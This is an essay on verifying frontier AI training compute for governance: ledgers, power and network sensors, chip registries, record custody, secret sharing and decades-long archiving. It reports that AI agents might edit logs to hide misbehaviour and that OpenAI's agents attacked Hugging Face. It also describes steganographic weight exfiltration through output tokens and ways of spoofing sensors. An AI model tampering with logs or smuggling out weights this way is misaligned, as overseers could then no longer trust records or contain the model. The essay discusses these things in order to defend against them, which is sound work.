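After 16 months of ordinary record-keeping problems, our developer could no longer show that it had stayed under the limit, even if it had done nothing wrong. One remedy is to let later evidence reduce an old remainder. If a cloud company's invoice turns up in 2028 and accounts for three million chip-hours from 2026, the verifier can subtract them from the 2026 remainder.

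Tracking the direction of each error also helps. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the explained total too high and sometimes too low, so they partly cancel. If each fortnight's error were random and typically 6%, the error over a year would typically be a little over 1%. A hidden run always lowers the explained total, so a remainder that stays at 6% from one fortnight to the next is much more suspicious than one that varies around zero.

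Carrying remainders forward works for one company's ledger, but a developer can also divide a job among several companies. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who split or modify workloads to avoid regulation. They derive a detection method from what cloud providers could realistically observe, and are fairly optimistic about it. But if a developer splits a run between two clouds, each provider sees only part of it, so someone has to combine their records.

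### Records made outside the company's control

Most entries in the ledger come from the developer's own job logs, which may be false. Independent devices could measure some of the same activity. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, namely network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They drew on 18 expert interviews and expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

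Sensors in a data centre, such as power meters, would give a rough, independent estimate of how much computing took place. A small trusted cluster would rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that they are genuine and measure how much computing they need. If the meters indicate 50 million chip-hours and the genuine jobs account for only 45 million, 5 million chip-hours are unexplained. This could work with existing chips, but someone would have to manufacture and install the sensors, protect them from tampering, and build the trusted cluster.

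*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a more detailed measurement, the electric current flowing into a GPU, a type of AI chip. It compares the current with a reference for the declared work and examines what happens if that reference is incomplete or corrupt. This weakness is important because if a developer could record the reference while secretly running a different job, that job would match the reference from then on. To repeat the comparison in 2031, a verifier would need both the reference and the readings.

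Frequent false alarms would make such a sensor impractical at our developer's scale. Even one false alarm per chip per year would mean about 270 a day across 100,000 chips, and each would need an explanation while the evidence was still fresh.

Network taps record more than power meters do because they capture the data that chips send each other. A verifier with a full copy of this data could look for differences from the declared job, but nobody yet has a reliable way to use it to establish that a cluster ran only that job. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Some taps could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would require new components next to the chips.

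### Fingerprinting the traffic of a whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. All information entering or leaving would pass through a gateway, which would hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer would keep the content. If the verifier later challenged a hash, the developer would have to deliver the matching data to a separate facility, which would check the data without showing them to the verifier.

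Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter divides the light in a fibre, so the developer receives a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The gateway also has to stop the developer from sending hidden information in the headers or timing of messages. It replaces free fields in the headers with random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and releases the messages on a fixed schedule.

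The verifier needs to challenge only a sample of the records. If the developer misreports 0.1% of them, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one, however much traffic there is. But the developer has to store all the content behind the hashes for as long as the agreement lasts, which conflicts with its promises to some customers never to store their data.

A secret run could still take place inside the building. The gateway makes it difficult to get the results out, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that other methods are needed to check how the chips are used. They also identify a serious leak in the answers a model gives to customers. These answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and a developer could use the variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. By their worst-case estimate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte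 model this way in under three days. Our developer's model would be about that size, and the developer's 100,000 chips would need less than five days to send it out.

Closing this leak requires chips to produce exactly repeatable outputs, so that a verifier can recompute them and find any hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that makes this possible under fixed conditions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also suggests recomputing outputs until the hidden capacity is below 0.01%, and estimates that a set of measures including this one might take about a year to implement.

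So far the gateway exists as a design and a small software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Specialised hardware already does similar work at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat it. The scheme also fails if the developer can communicate with its chips another way, such as through a hidden radio, so the building needs physical monitoring.

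*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system that connects network taps to a separate environment for checking the data. This system also avoids any digital component that both sides must trust, and relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

### Receipts from the chips themselves

Chips could also produce signed receipts for their own work. Some security features of this kind are already common because companies use them to protect their data. In the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" of Petrie and colleagues, the second processor in each enclosure would monitor all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip and sign statements about the chip's activity. Software could then combine statements from thousands of chips into one, for example that a model used less than a certain number of FLOP, without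 revealing the exact number to the verifier.

Receipts like these would suit a ledger because the verifier could also learn from missing ones. If a chip on the list produced no receipt for three weeks in October, the verifier would know which 504 chip-hours to ask about. When someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret key and can no longer sign anything. But receipts already sent to an outside server would remain, so the owner couldn't destroy the chip's history by breaking the chip.

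Petrie and colleagues published this as a design in April 2025 and named several unsolved technical problems. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected that early versions might have to compromise on security and support only simple rules. The related protection in GPUs at that time didn't cover jobs spread over several GPUs, so it couldn't cover any frontier training run. Chips without adequate security might also need to be replaced, whereas some external taps and sensors could be added to chips companies already own.

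None of this technology was ready for use in a treaty by December 2026. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then allow the data centres to reopen. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that the government coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. That would be a sensible next step, because most of these methods have never been tested on a real cluster whose owner wants to cheat.

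### Chips that nobody declared

A chip registry would help the verifier detect chips missing from the ledger. It would list each chip by serial number, with its owner and location, and the manufacturer would create the entry when it sold the chip. Each later owner would report transfers, and whoever destroyed the chip would have to prove it. If the registry shows that 120,000 chips went to our developer and its ledger accounts for 100,000, the verifier knows that 20,000 are missing, but not where they are.

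The final entry matters especially for a check in 2031, because without proof of destruction, some of the chips our developer says it scrapped could be running in another country under another name.

A recent case in China shows how a serial number can come to light. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* relays a Bloomberg report that the company Shanghai Shuoyao used a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a $14 million loan. The company's application, filed with Chinese regulators, included the rack's serial number. Another company had borrowed against a Blackwell system in the same Shanghai data centre a year earlier. The United States bans the export of these chips to China without a licence. An investigator could have used a registry to find out who was supposed to have the rack, and started there in tracing how it got to Shanghai.

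Sales figures give a much vaguer picture. *How Billions in Nvidia AI Power Reached China* (2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was allegedly set to send $12 billion of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Whether the chips arrived is unknown, and Megaspeed says it obeys the law. At an assumed $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days at 40% utilisation.

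The same article cites a claim by Culper Research that China accounted for at least 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue last fiscal year. Culper is a short-seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Nvidia's filing attributes about 9% of its total revenue to customers based in China and Hong Kong. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things and a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without buying any.

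That kind of rental was legal until recently, and a registry that lists only owners does not record it. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around export controls. Townhall reports that the rule would require companies to vet their customers closely or face severe penalties. If cloud companies keep the results of these checks, a verifier could use them to link a rented chip to the company that used it.

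The finished model may also contain evidence of the hardware used to train it. Training starts from random weights, which the chips generate in parallel, and their pattern depends on how many processing units each chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the group UnemploymentLabs found the Blackwell patterns in several Chinese models whose weights are public. The group reproduced the patterns with the same chips and software, and the match disappeared when the group changed the number of units.

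The researchers caution that their method doesn't reveal where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. It also needs the weights, so it can't expose a secret model kept in-house. For a declared model, though, it gives the verifier another reason to want the final snapshot. If our developer declared only H100s but the weights showed a Blackwell pattern, its ledger would be missing some chips.

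Inspections can follow up on such clues. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a developer that spreads a forbidden training run over many small sites. MIRI advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, and under the agreement it proposes, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. The developer could disguise the traffic between its sites, but evidence at one might lead inspectors to the others. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That conclusion depends on inspectors arriving while the chips are running, or at least before the owner has removed them.

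Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can provide the first clue that a report is incomplete. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as the layer closest to ready, since they need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute in other countries without those countries' cooperation. The need is greatest where a modest number of hidden chips would make a large difference. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so the same smuggled shipment would increase China's total by a far larger percentage than America's.

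Intelligence is difficult to use as evidence because a government that reveals it may also reveal how it was obtained. Commercial satellite images don't have that problem, and companies can archive them. If our developer had a secret data centre in October 2026, an inspector who arrived in 2031 might find an empty hall. An image from 2026 could still show the cooling equipment on the roof, but it couldn't show what the chips inside were computing.

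## Who should hold the records, and who may read them?

A verifier in 2031 can use job logs, power readings and satellite images from 2026 only if someone has kept them and will hand them over. A custodian can fail by destroying a record, altering it, leaking it, or withholding it from someone entitled to see it. The likelihood of each failure depends on who the custodian is.

### Four forms of custody

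| Who holds the records | Who could destroy them | Who could alter them unnoticed | Who could leak them | Who could withhold them | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which publishes only hashes | Developer | Nobody, once the hash is public | Developer | Developer | US brokers' records |
| Developer, with copies at an auditor or regulator | Only both together | Only both together, if there is no public hash | Either | Auditor or regulator, from everyone else | Nuclear material reports |
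| Rival parties, with a full copy each | Only all together | Only all together | Any of them | Nobody, from the other parties | Argentina and Brazil's nuclear agency |
| Neutral escrow agent | Agent, if the developer deletes its own copy | Agent, if there is no public hash | Agent or developer | Agent, if it disputes the terms of release | Software escrow |

If our developer keeps its own records, its secrets stay in one place. The deposited hash exposes later changes, but it can't stop the developer from deleting a log or refusing to open it. US brokers also keep their own records, but under a stricter rule. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a format that nobody can overwrite or a system that logs every change. An executive or outside firm must also promise to give regulators access. These safeguards protect only records that reach the archive. Between 2021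 and 2024, US regulators fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because staff had discussed business on private messaging apps and the firms had kept no copies.

AI developers have an additional problem, because their own agents may be able to edit the logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour. It wants developers to treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. At least one copy of each log should therefore be somewhere the agents can't reach.

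An auditor or regulator can hold that copy. Under nuclear safeguards agreements, states keep records of their nuclear material and send reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare the reports with the records at each plant. A state that rewrote its records would still have to explain why they differed from its earlier reports. But the agency keeps most of this information confidential, so outsiders have to rely on its conclusions.

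Argentina and Brazil, which both once ran nuclear programmes outside international safeguards, set up a joint agency in 1991 to account for nuclear material in both countries. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Rival AI powers could hold compute ledgers in the same way. Training transcripts are harder to handle this way because they contain everything a rival needs to copy the model, whereas a rival can't learn how to enrich uranium from a record of how much a plant holds.

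In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with an agent, which releases the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Deposits can be incomplete or out of date, so some customers pay the agent to test whether it can build the program from what it received. An escrow agent for AI records could run a similar test by replaying one segment of training.

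Who holds which records will depend partly on their size. A year of utilisation data for our developer's 100,000 chips fits on one hard drive, so an auditor, a regulator and an escrow agent could each hold an encrypted copy. Petabytes of snapshots will probably have to stay with the developer or its cloud provider.

### Splitting a key among five custodians

Encrypted copies of the records can be distributed widely and safely, but someone has to hold the key. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes threshold secret sharing, which divides a key into shares so that a chosen number of them restores it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

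Suppose the key is the number 20, and the developer wants any three of five custodians to be able to restore it. The developer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 3, and uses the curve y = 20 + 4x + 3x² to calculate the shares. Custodian 1 gets the value at x = 1, which is 27. The others get 40, 59, 84 and 115. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, and its value at x = 0 is the key. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is:

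3 × 27 − 3 × 40 + 59 = 20

If custodians 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out only that the key equals custodian 3's share minus 39, and they don't know that share. Real systems use very large keys and calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone with two shares.

Suppose each custodian independently has a 10% chance of losing its share over a decade. The key is gone only if at least three of them do:

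10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Giving all five custodians the whole key would make its loss even less likely, but any one of them could then leak it. If each also has a 10% chance of leaking what it holds, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of leaking the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Five holders with the whole key | 0.001% | 41% |
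| Five holders with shares, any three restore it | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These figures depend on the custodians failing independently. If three of them store their shares with the same cloud company, and that company has a 10% chance of losing its data, the chance of losing the key is 10% again. A 2% chance that a war or a flaw in shared software destroys all five shares raises the chance of losing the key from 0.9% to about 2.8%. Shares can also leak together, since one government could seize three of them if three custodians are on its territory. The custodians should therefore be in different countries and use different storage companies and software.

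Under a treaty, two rival states could each hold two of five shares, with a neutral body holding the fifth. Any three shares would open the archive, so neither state could open it alone or keep it closed by refusing to cooperate. But the neutral body would come under heavy pressure, since either state could open the archive with its help.

The internet's domain name system already relies on a similar arrangement. Seven volunteers hold the means to restore a backup of its master signing key, and any five of them are enough.

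Secret sharing protects only the key, so someone still has to keep the encrypted files. The developer could also hand out useless shares, although some versions of the method let custodians check their shares on receipt. Once three custodians restore a key, they can read everything it unlocks. Using a separate key for each quarter would let a verifier investigate October 2026 while records from other quarters stay encrypted.

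### Checking records without taking them away

A central archive of frontier training records would hold trade secrets, model weights and some personal data from several companies, so one theft could expose them all. Evaluators that hold much less are already targets. METR (2026) described two of its own security incidents from that year. In March, thieves stole an access key from a researcher's cloud server and used about $600,000 of credits for public models over about three weeks. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from sensitive models. It believes the attackers never reached that data.

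To limit how much any one person can leak, METR uses six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models animal codenames (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. The same approach would suit an archive of compute records, because someone checking chip inventories doesn't need to see the training data.

Another way to reduce the risk is to inspect the records on site. In July and August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test how it monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. This protects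 secrets well, but OpenAI, the company under review, now holds any notes that stayed on those devices.

A sealed machine can check a declaration without revealing secrets to the inspectors. Britain and Norway worked on such a device for nuclear disarmament from 2007. It measures the radiation from an object and shows only a green or red light, so inspectors learn whether the object fits its declaration but not how it was built. Shavit's trusted cluster applies the same idea to training transcripts. Both sides have to trust the machine, so they might build several, let the inspectors choose one at random for the check, and take another apart.

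Even yes-or-no answers reveal information about a run. If the verifier can choose any figure and ask whether a run used more compute than that, ten questions can narrow the amount to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance. For our developer, it would be enough to ask whether any run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

Disclosing records in stages, as in the treaty escrow for North Korea, limits what each reader learns. An auditor could read the chip-hour totals every quarter, see individual jobs only after a discrepancy, and send snapshots to the sealed machine only if the dispute continued. Some records also become less sensitive over time. A utilisation figure from 2026 will probably be worth little to a competitor by 2031, though stolen weights may still be dangerous.

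### Customer data under zero-retention contracts

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't store what they send or what the model answers. These contracts protect medical and legal secrets, but they prevent a verifier from checking later that customer traffic was genuine.

The gap could be large enough to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 47 million chip-hours. Our developer's ledger attributes 220 million chip-hours to serving customers. If 30% of that work is under zero-retention contracts, the developer has no text to support 66 million of those chip-hours.

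The developer can still keep its traffic totals and bills. It could also keep a hash of each conversation plus a random string, while the customer keeps the text. This would suit a bank that has to store its records anyway, but not a customer that wants no copy to exist. For that customer, a sealed machine could immediately recompute a random sample of answers, record whether they matched and delete the text. The verifier in 2031 would then have to trust that the machine worked properly in 2026, because nobody could repeat the test.

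Outside evaluators can also ask for zero retention, meaning that the developer doesn't keep records of their tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, one company offered this on request before a model's release, where technically feasible. Another planned to ask evaluators whether it could keep the relevant records. Deleting the records keeps secret test questions from the developer, but leaves the evaluator with the only detailed record of the test.

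### Working papers and the independence of auditors

Accountants have the most developed rules for keeping an auditor's evidence, largely because of the Enron scandal. In October 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen shredded papers from their audits of Enron as regulators began to investigate the energy company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a rule that auditors must keep their working papers (the notes, calculations and correspondence behind an audit opinion) for seven years. An auditor who knowingly destroys them can go to prison.

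An audit team's working papers must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did and concluded. Soon after issuing its report, the team has to assemble a final set of these papers. It can add documents later if it records who added them, when and why, but it can't remove any. A government-supervised board then reads samples of the papers, inspecting the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

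The company under audit still pays the auditor. To reduce the company's influence, the Act requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and set the fee. It also bans auditors from many kinds of consulting for the same client and requires a new lead partner every five years.

AI evaluators have no equivalent set of rules. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. The $600,000 of stolen credits had been a gift from a developer. METR could probably manage without free credits, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs access to unreleased models to do this work, and only the developers can give it that access.

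*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues that the White House Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm reviews safety controls it helped design. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from the minimum qualifications she recommends. Her description of the gap is still sound, and the National Law Review makes the same point about independence. It is less clear whether accreditation would improve audits of frontier developers, because few accredited firms are likely to have much experience testing frontier models.

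Working papers matter because published reviews often rest on private evidence. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. Anyone rechecking either review in 2031 would need the private evidence, but no rule like the accountants' seven-year retention rule requires METR to keep it.

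An evaluator's working papers should also record what its AI tools did. After the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One researcher said the agents' outputs were often wrong or missing key details. To recheck the findings, a later reader would need the agents' instructions, their outputs and the logs they searched.

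### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety evidence because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators are supposed to examine that evidence on the public's behalf. They shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

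CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* give the main terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic. For OpenAI, the fullest published terms are Apollo's, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
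|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, snapshots, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
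| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

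Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture with METR because evaluators may also work for competitors, though Clubic reports that Anthropic aims to share details when they really matter. If architecture includes the number of parameters, METR can't make the second estimate of training compute, which uses parameters and tokens. Without customer data, METR also can't check that the chip-hours attributed to customers went to real customers. METR's access therefore seems better suited to judging the risks of Anthropic's models than to auditing a compute ledger.

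Only some evaluators at Anthropic get these terms. CNA describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic chooses who gets into each tier, just as OpenAI chooses its own assessors.

OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed more. Transluce has six weeks to examine alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi likens this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined.

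Critics say OpenAI has not given its assessors the employee-like access it promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read Slack, the company's internal messaging service (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the evidence a verifier of governance commitments would want most.

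Staffing is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a manager at the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He predicts the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Security companies have an interest in larger audits, but his concern is consistent with what happened after the Hugging Face attack, when the researchers at OpenAI struggled with the volume of material.

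Even if assessors have good access in 2026, few records of their work may be left for a verifier in 2031. Published accounts of the agreements mention no retention period for the evaluators' notes. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but Apollo's notes may be the only record of what the employee said. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. An assessor could guard against later edits by depositing a hash of its original findings before the time for fixes begins.

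### The government as custodian

A government agency can compel companies to hand over records and is unlikely to go bankrupt, but it can also use the records against the company that supplied them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that included the Hugging Face attack. A developer may hesitate to give an agency more records than the law requires if the state's lawyers could later use them in court.

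In the United States, an agency's duty to keep information depends on whether it counts as a federal record. A federal record is information that an agency makes or receives in its work and that is worth preserving as evidence or for its content. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a 2026 memorandum from the National Archives, explains that information on an outside AI platform is not necessarily "received" unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use.

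The memorandum is about tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the same definition would presumably apply to a compute ledger on a developer's website. If a federal inspector reads our developer's 2026 ledger there and saves nothing, the agency may have no record of it in 2031. If the inspector downloads the ledger for an investigation, it probably becomes a federal record, and the agency can dispose of it only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

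Those schedules can be short. Under the memorandum, agencies can destroy "transitory" AI-related records when they no longer need them, and "intermediary" ones as soon as they create the next record. Suppose an agency uses an AI tool to compare our developer's ledger with its power bills, then writes a one-page finding. If the comparison counts as intermediary, the agency could keep the finding and delete the comparison. An audit trail that an employee keeps only for personal convenience is probably not a federal record.

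Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. For compute reports, an agency could avoid much of this problem by downloading each ledger when it arrives and asking the National Archives for a records schedule that covers both the ledger and the agency's analysis of it. The schedule would require keeping both for as long as anyone is building on the models concerned.

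## How can records stay readable and provable for decades?

If developers and agencies keep compute records for as long as anyone is building on a model, some records from 2026 will have to last until 2046 or beyond. Over 20 years, a record can become unusable because its drive fails, the software that opens it disappears or its owner goes out of business. A record can also stay readable but no longer prove anything if someone learns to forge the signature that shows who wrote it and when.

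### Copies, formats and successors

A hard drive with a 1.5% chance of failing in any given year has a 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26%, chance of failing within 20 years. If three custodians each put a copy of a record on such a drive and never check it, they have a 1.8% chance of losing all three copies in that time. If they check the drives every year and replace any that have failed, they lose the record only when all three fail in the same year. The chance of that happening within 20 years is about 1 in 15,000.

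Drives can also return wrong data without reporting an error. Each custodian therefore rehashes its files regularly, compares the results with the hashes from January 2027, and replaces any damaged file with a good copy from another custodian. Research libraries have protected electronic journals in a similar way since about 2000 through Stanford's LOCKSS project ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe").

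An intact copy is useless without a machine that can read it. NASA's Lunar Orbiter probes photographed the Moon in 1966 and 1967. The tapes survived, but to recover the images four decades later, engineers had to restore obsolete tape drives that an archivist had kept in her garage. Our developer can avoid most of this trouble by exporting its logs as plain text in January 2027, with a document that explains each column and unit and a table that links job names like "c7-retry-3" to models.

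Archivists often convert files from an ageing format to a newer one, but any conversion changes the hash, so the converted log no longer matches the deposit. The custodian should therefore keep the original file even when no current program opens it. The custodian can store the converted file next to the original, with the conversion program and a signed note that lists both hashes. A verifier who doubts the conversion can repeat it or compare a few entries by hand.

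Encrypted copies also become unreadable if their key is lost. Custodians who each hold a share of the key can practise restoring it once a year on an offline machine, so that they discover a missing share while the remaining ones are still enough to rebuild it.

The most likely threat to a 20-year record may be the end of the company that holds it. A buyer may shut down the old company's systems, or a bankruptcy administrator may stop paying the cloud bill. The developer should therefore name a successor custodian in advance, in a contract that specifies what triggers the transfer, and pay for storage upfront. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, three copies of a one-terabyte archive cost $14,400 over 20 years, which is a small expense for a company that spends about $100 million on a single training run.

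### Replaying a 2026 run in 2046

Unlike the reader of an ordinary archive, a verifier who replays a segment of our developer's largest run needs more than the training transcript, because the results also depend on the H100 chips and the software that ran on them. By 2046, probably nobody will make H100s, and the software for newer chips may not run the old code.

The developer could put some working machines into storage. Its model has 500 billion parameters, so the weights and optimiser state take about 7 terabytes, which just fits in the memory of 88 H100s. Sixteen servers, or 128 chips, would leave some memory for the calculation. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 17 days to replay one of the run's 1,000 segments. That is practical for a single disputed segment, but replaying 300 segments would take about 14 years.

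A programmer could also write an emulator that runs on new chips and reproduces the old chips' arithmetic exactly, including the rounding. It would run slowly, and the programmer would have to know exactly how an H100 rounds when it adds long lists of numbers. Nvidia doesn't publish all of these details, so someone would need to obtain or measure them while the chips still work.

The simplest option is to replay the segment on current chips and accept small differences, but the verifier has to know how large a difference the change of chips alone can cause. Custodians can measure this each time they retire a generation of chips by replaying the same few segments on the old chips and their successors and recording how much the results differ. By 2046, a series of these comparisons would link the H100 to the chips then in use. Each comparison adds uncertainty, so after several generations the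 test might catch only crude fakes.

| What to archive with a segment | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Disk image and source code of all the software, including drivers and compilers | To run or rewrite the training program |
| Chip model and firmware version | To choose or emulate the right hardware |
| Division of the model and data among the chips | To add the numbers in the same order |
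| Random seeds and number formats | To repeat the same choices and rounding |
| A short test calculation with its exact result | To check that the rebuilt system works |
| Differences between repeated runs, on the same and on newer chips | To set the tolerance |

It would be safer still to replay a random sample of segments in 2027, while the chips are still in common use, and archive the signed result. A verifier in 2046 would have to trust whoever did the replay and couldn't choose other segments, but it could rely on the signed result if nobody could get the old software running.

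### Forging an old record

Suppose our developer signs its compute report in January 2027, and in 2034 somebody finds a fast way to calculate a secret signing key from the matching public key. That person can write a different report, date it January 2027 and sign it as the developer. If the time-stamping service used the same type of signature, the forger can add a matching timestamp. A rival could use the forgery to frame the developer, or the developer could disown its genuine report by claiming it was forged.

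A signed report can withstand a later break in its cryptography better than an encrypted secret can. If a spy copies an encrypted archive in 2026 and learns to break the encryption in 2034, the spy can read everything, and the owner can do nothing after the theft to prevent it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. With a signed report, an attacker can forge rival versions only after breaking the signature scheme. If independent evidence shows that the genuine report existed before the break, a verifier can accept it and reject any version that appeared later.

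Much of the concern so far has been that a large enough quantum computer could break both the encryption and the signatures in common use, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such a machine. Internet companies have introduced it for encryption first and mostly left signatures for later, because someone impersonating a bank has to forge its signature at the time of the attack. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports that, of 40 well-known websites tested, 37 used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures. This order makes sense for websites but not for archives, because a report from 2027 may not be seriously checked until 2046, and a forger has until then to learn how to fake it.

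### The discoveries of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are secure only if certain problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure are hard to solve. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are large enough.

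Anthropic's algorithm improves how the running time grows with n, the size of each structured component. If one method takes 2^n steps and another takes n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 increases the first from 2^1,024 steps to 2^2,048, but the second only from 2^100 to 2^121. The algorithm's running time grows like the second method's, but with much larger constants.

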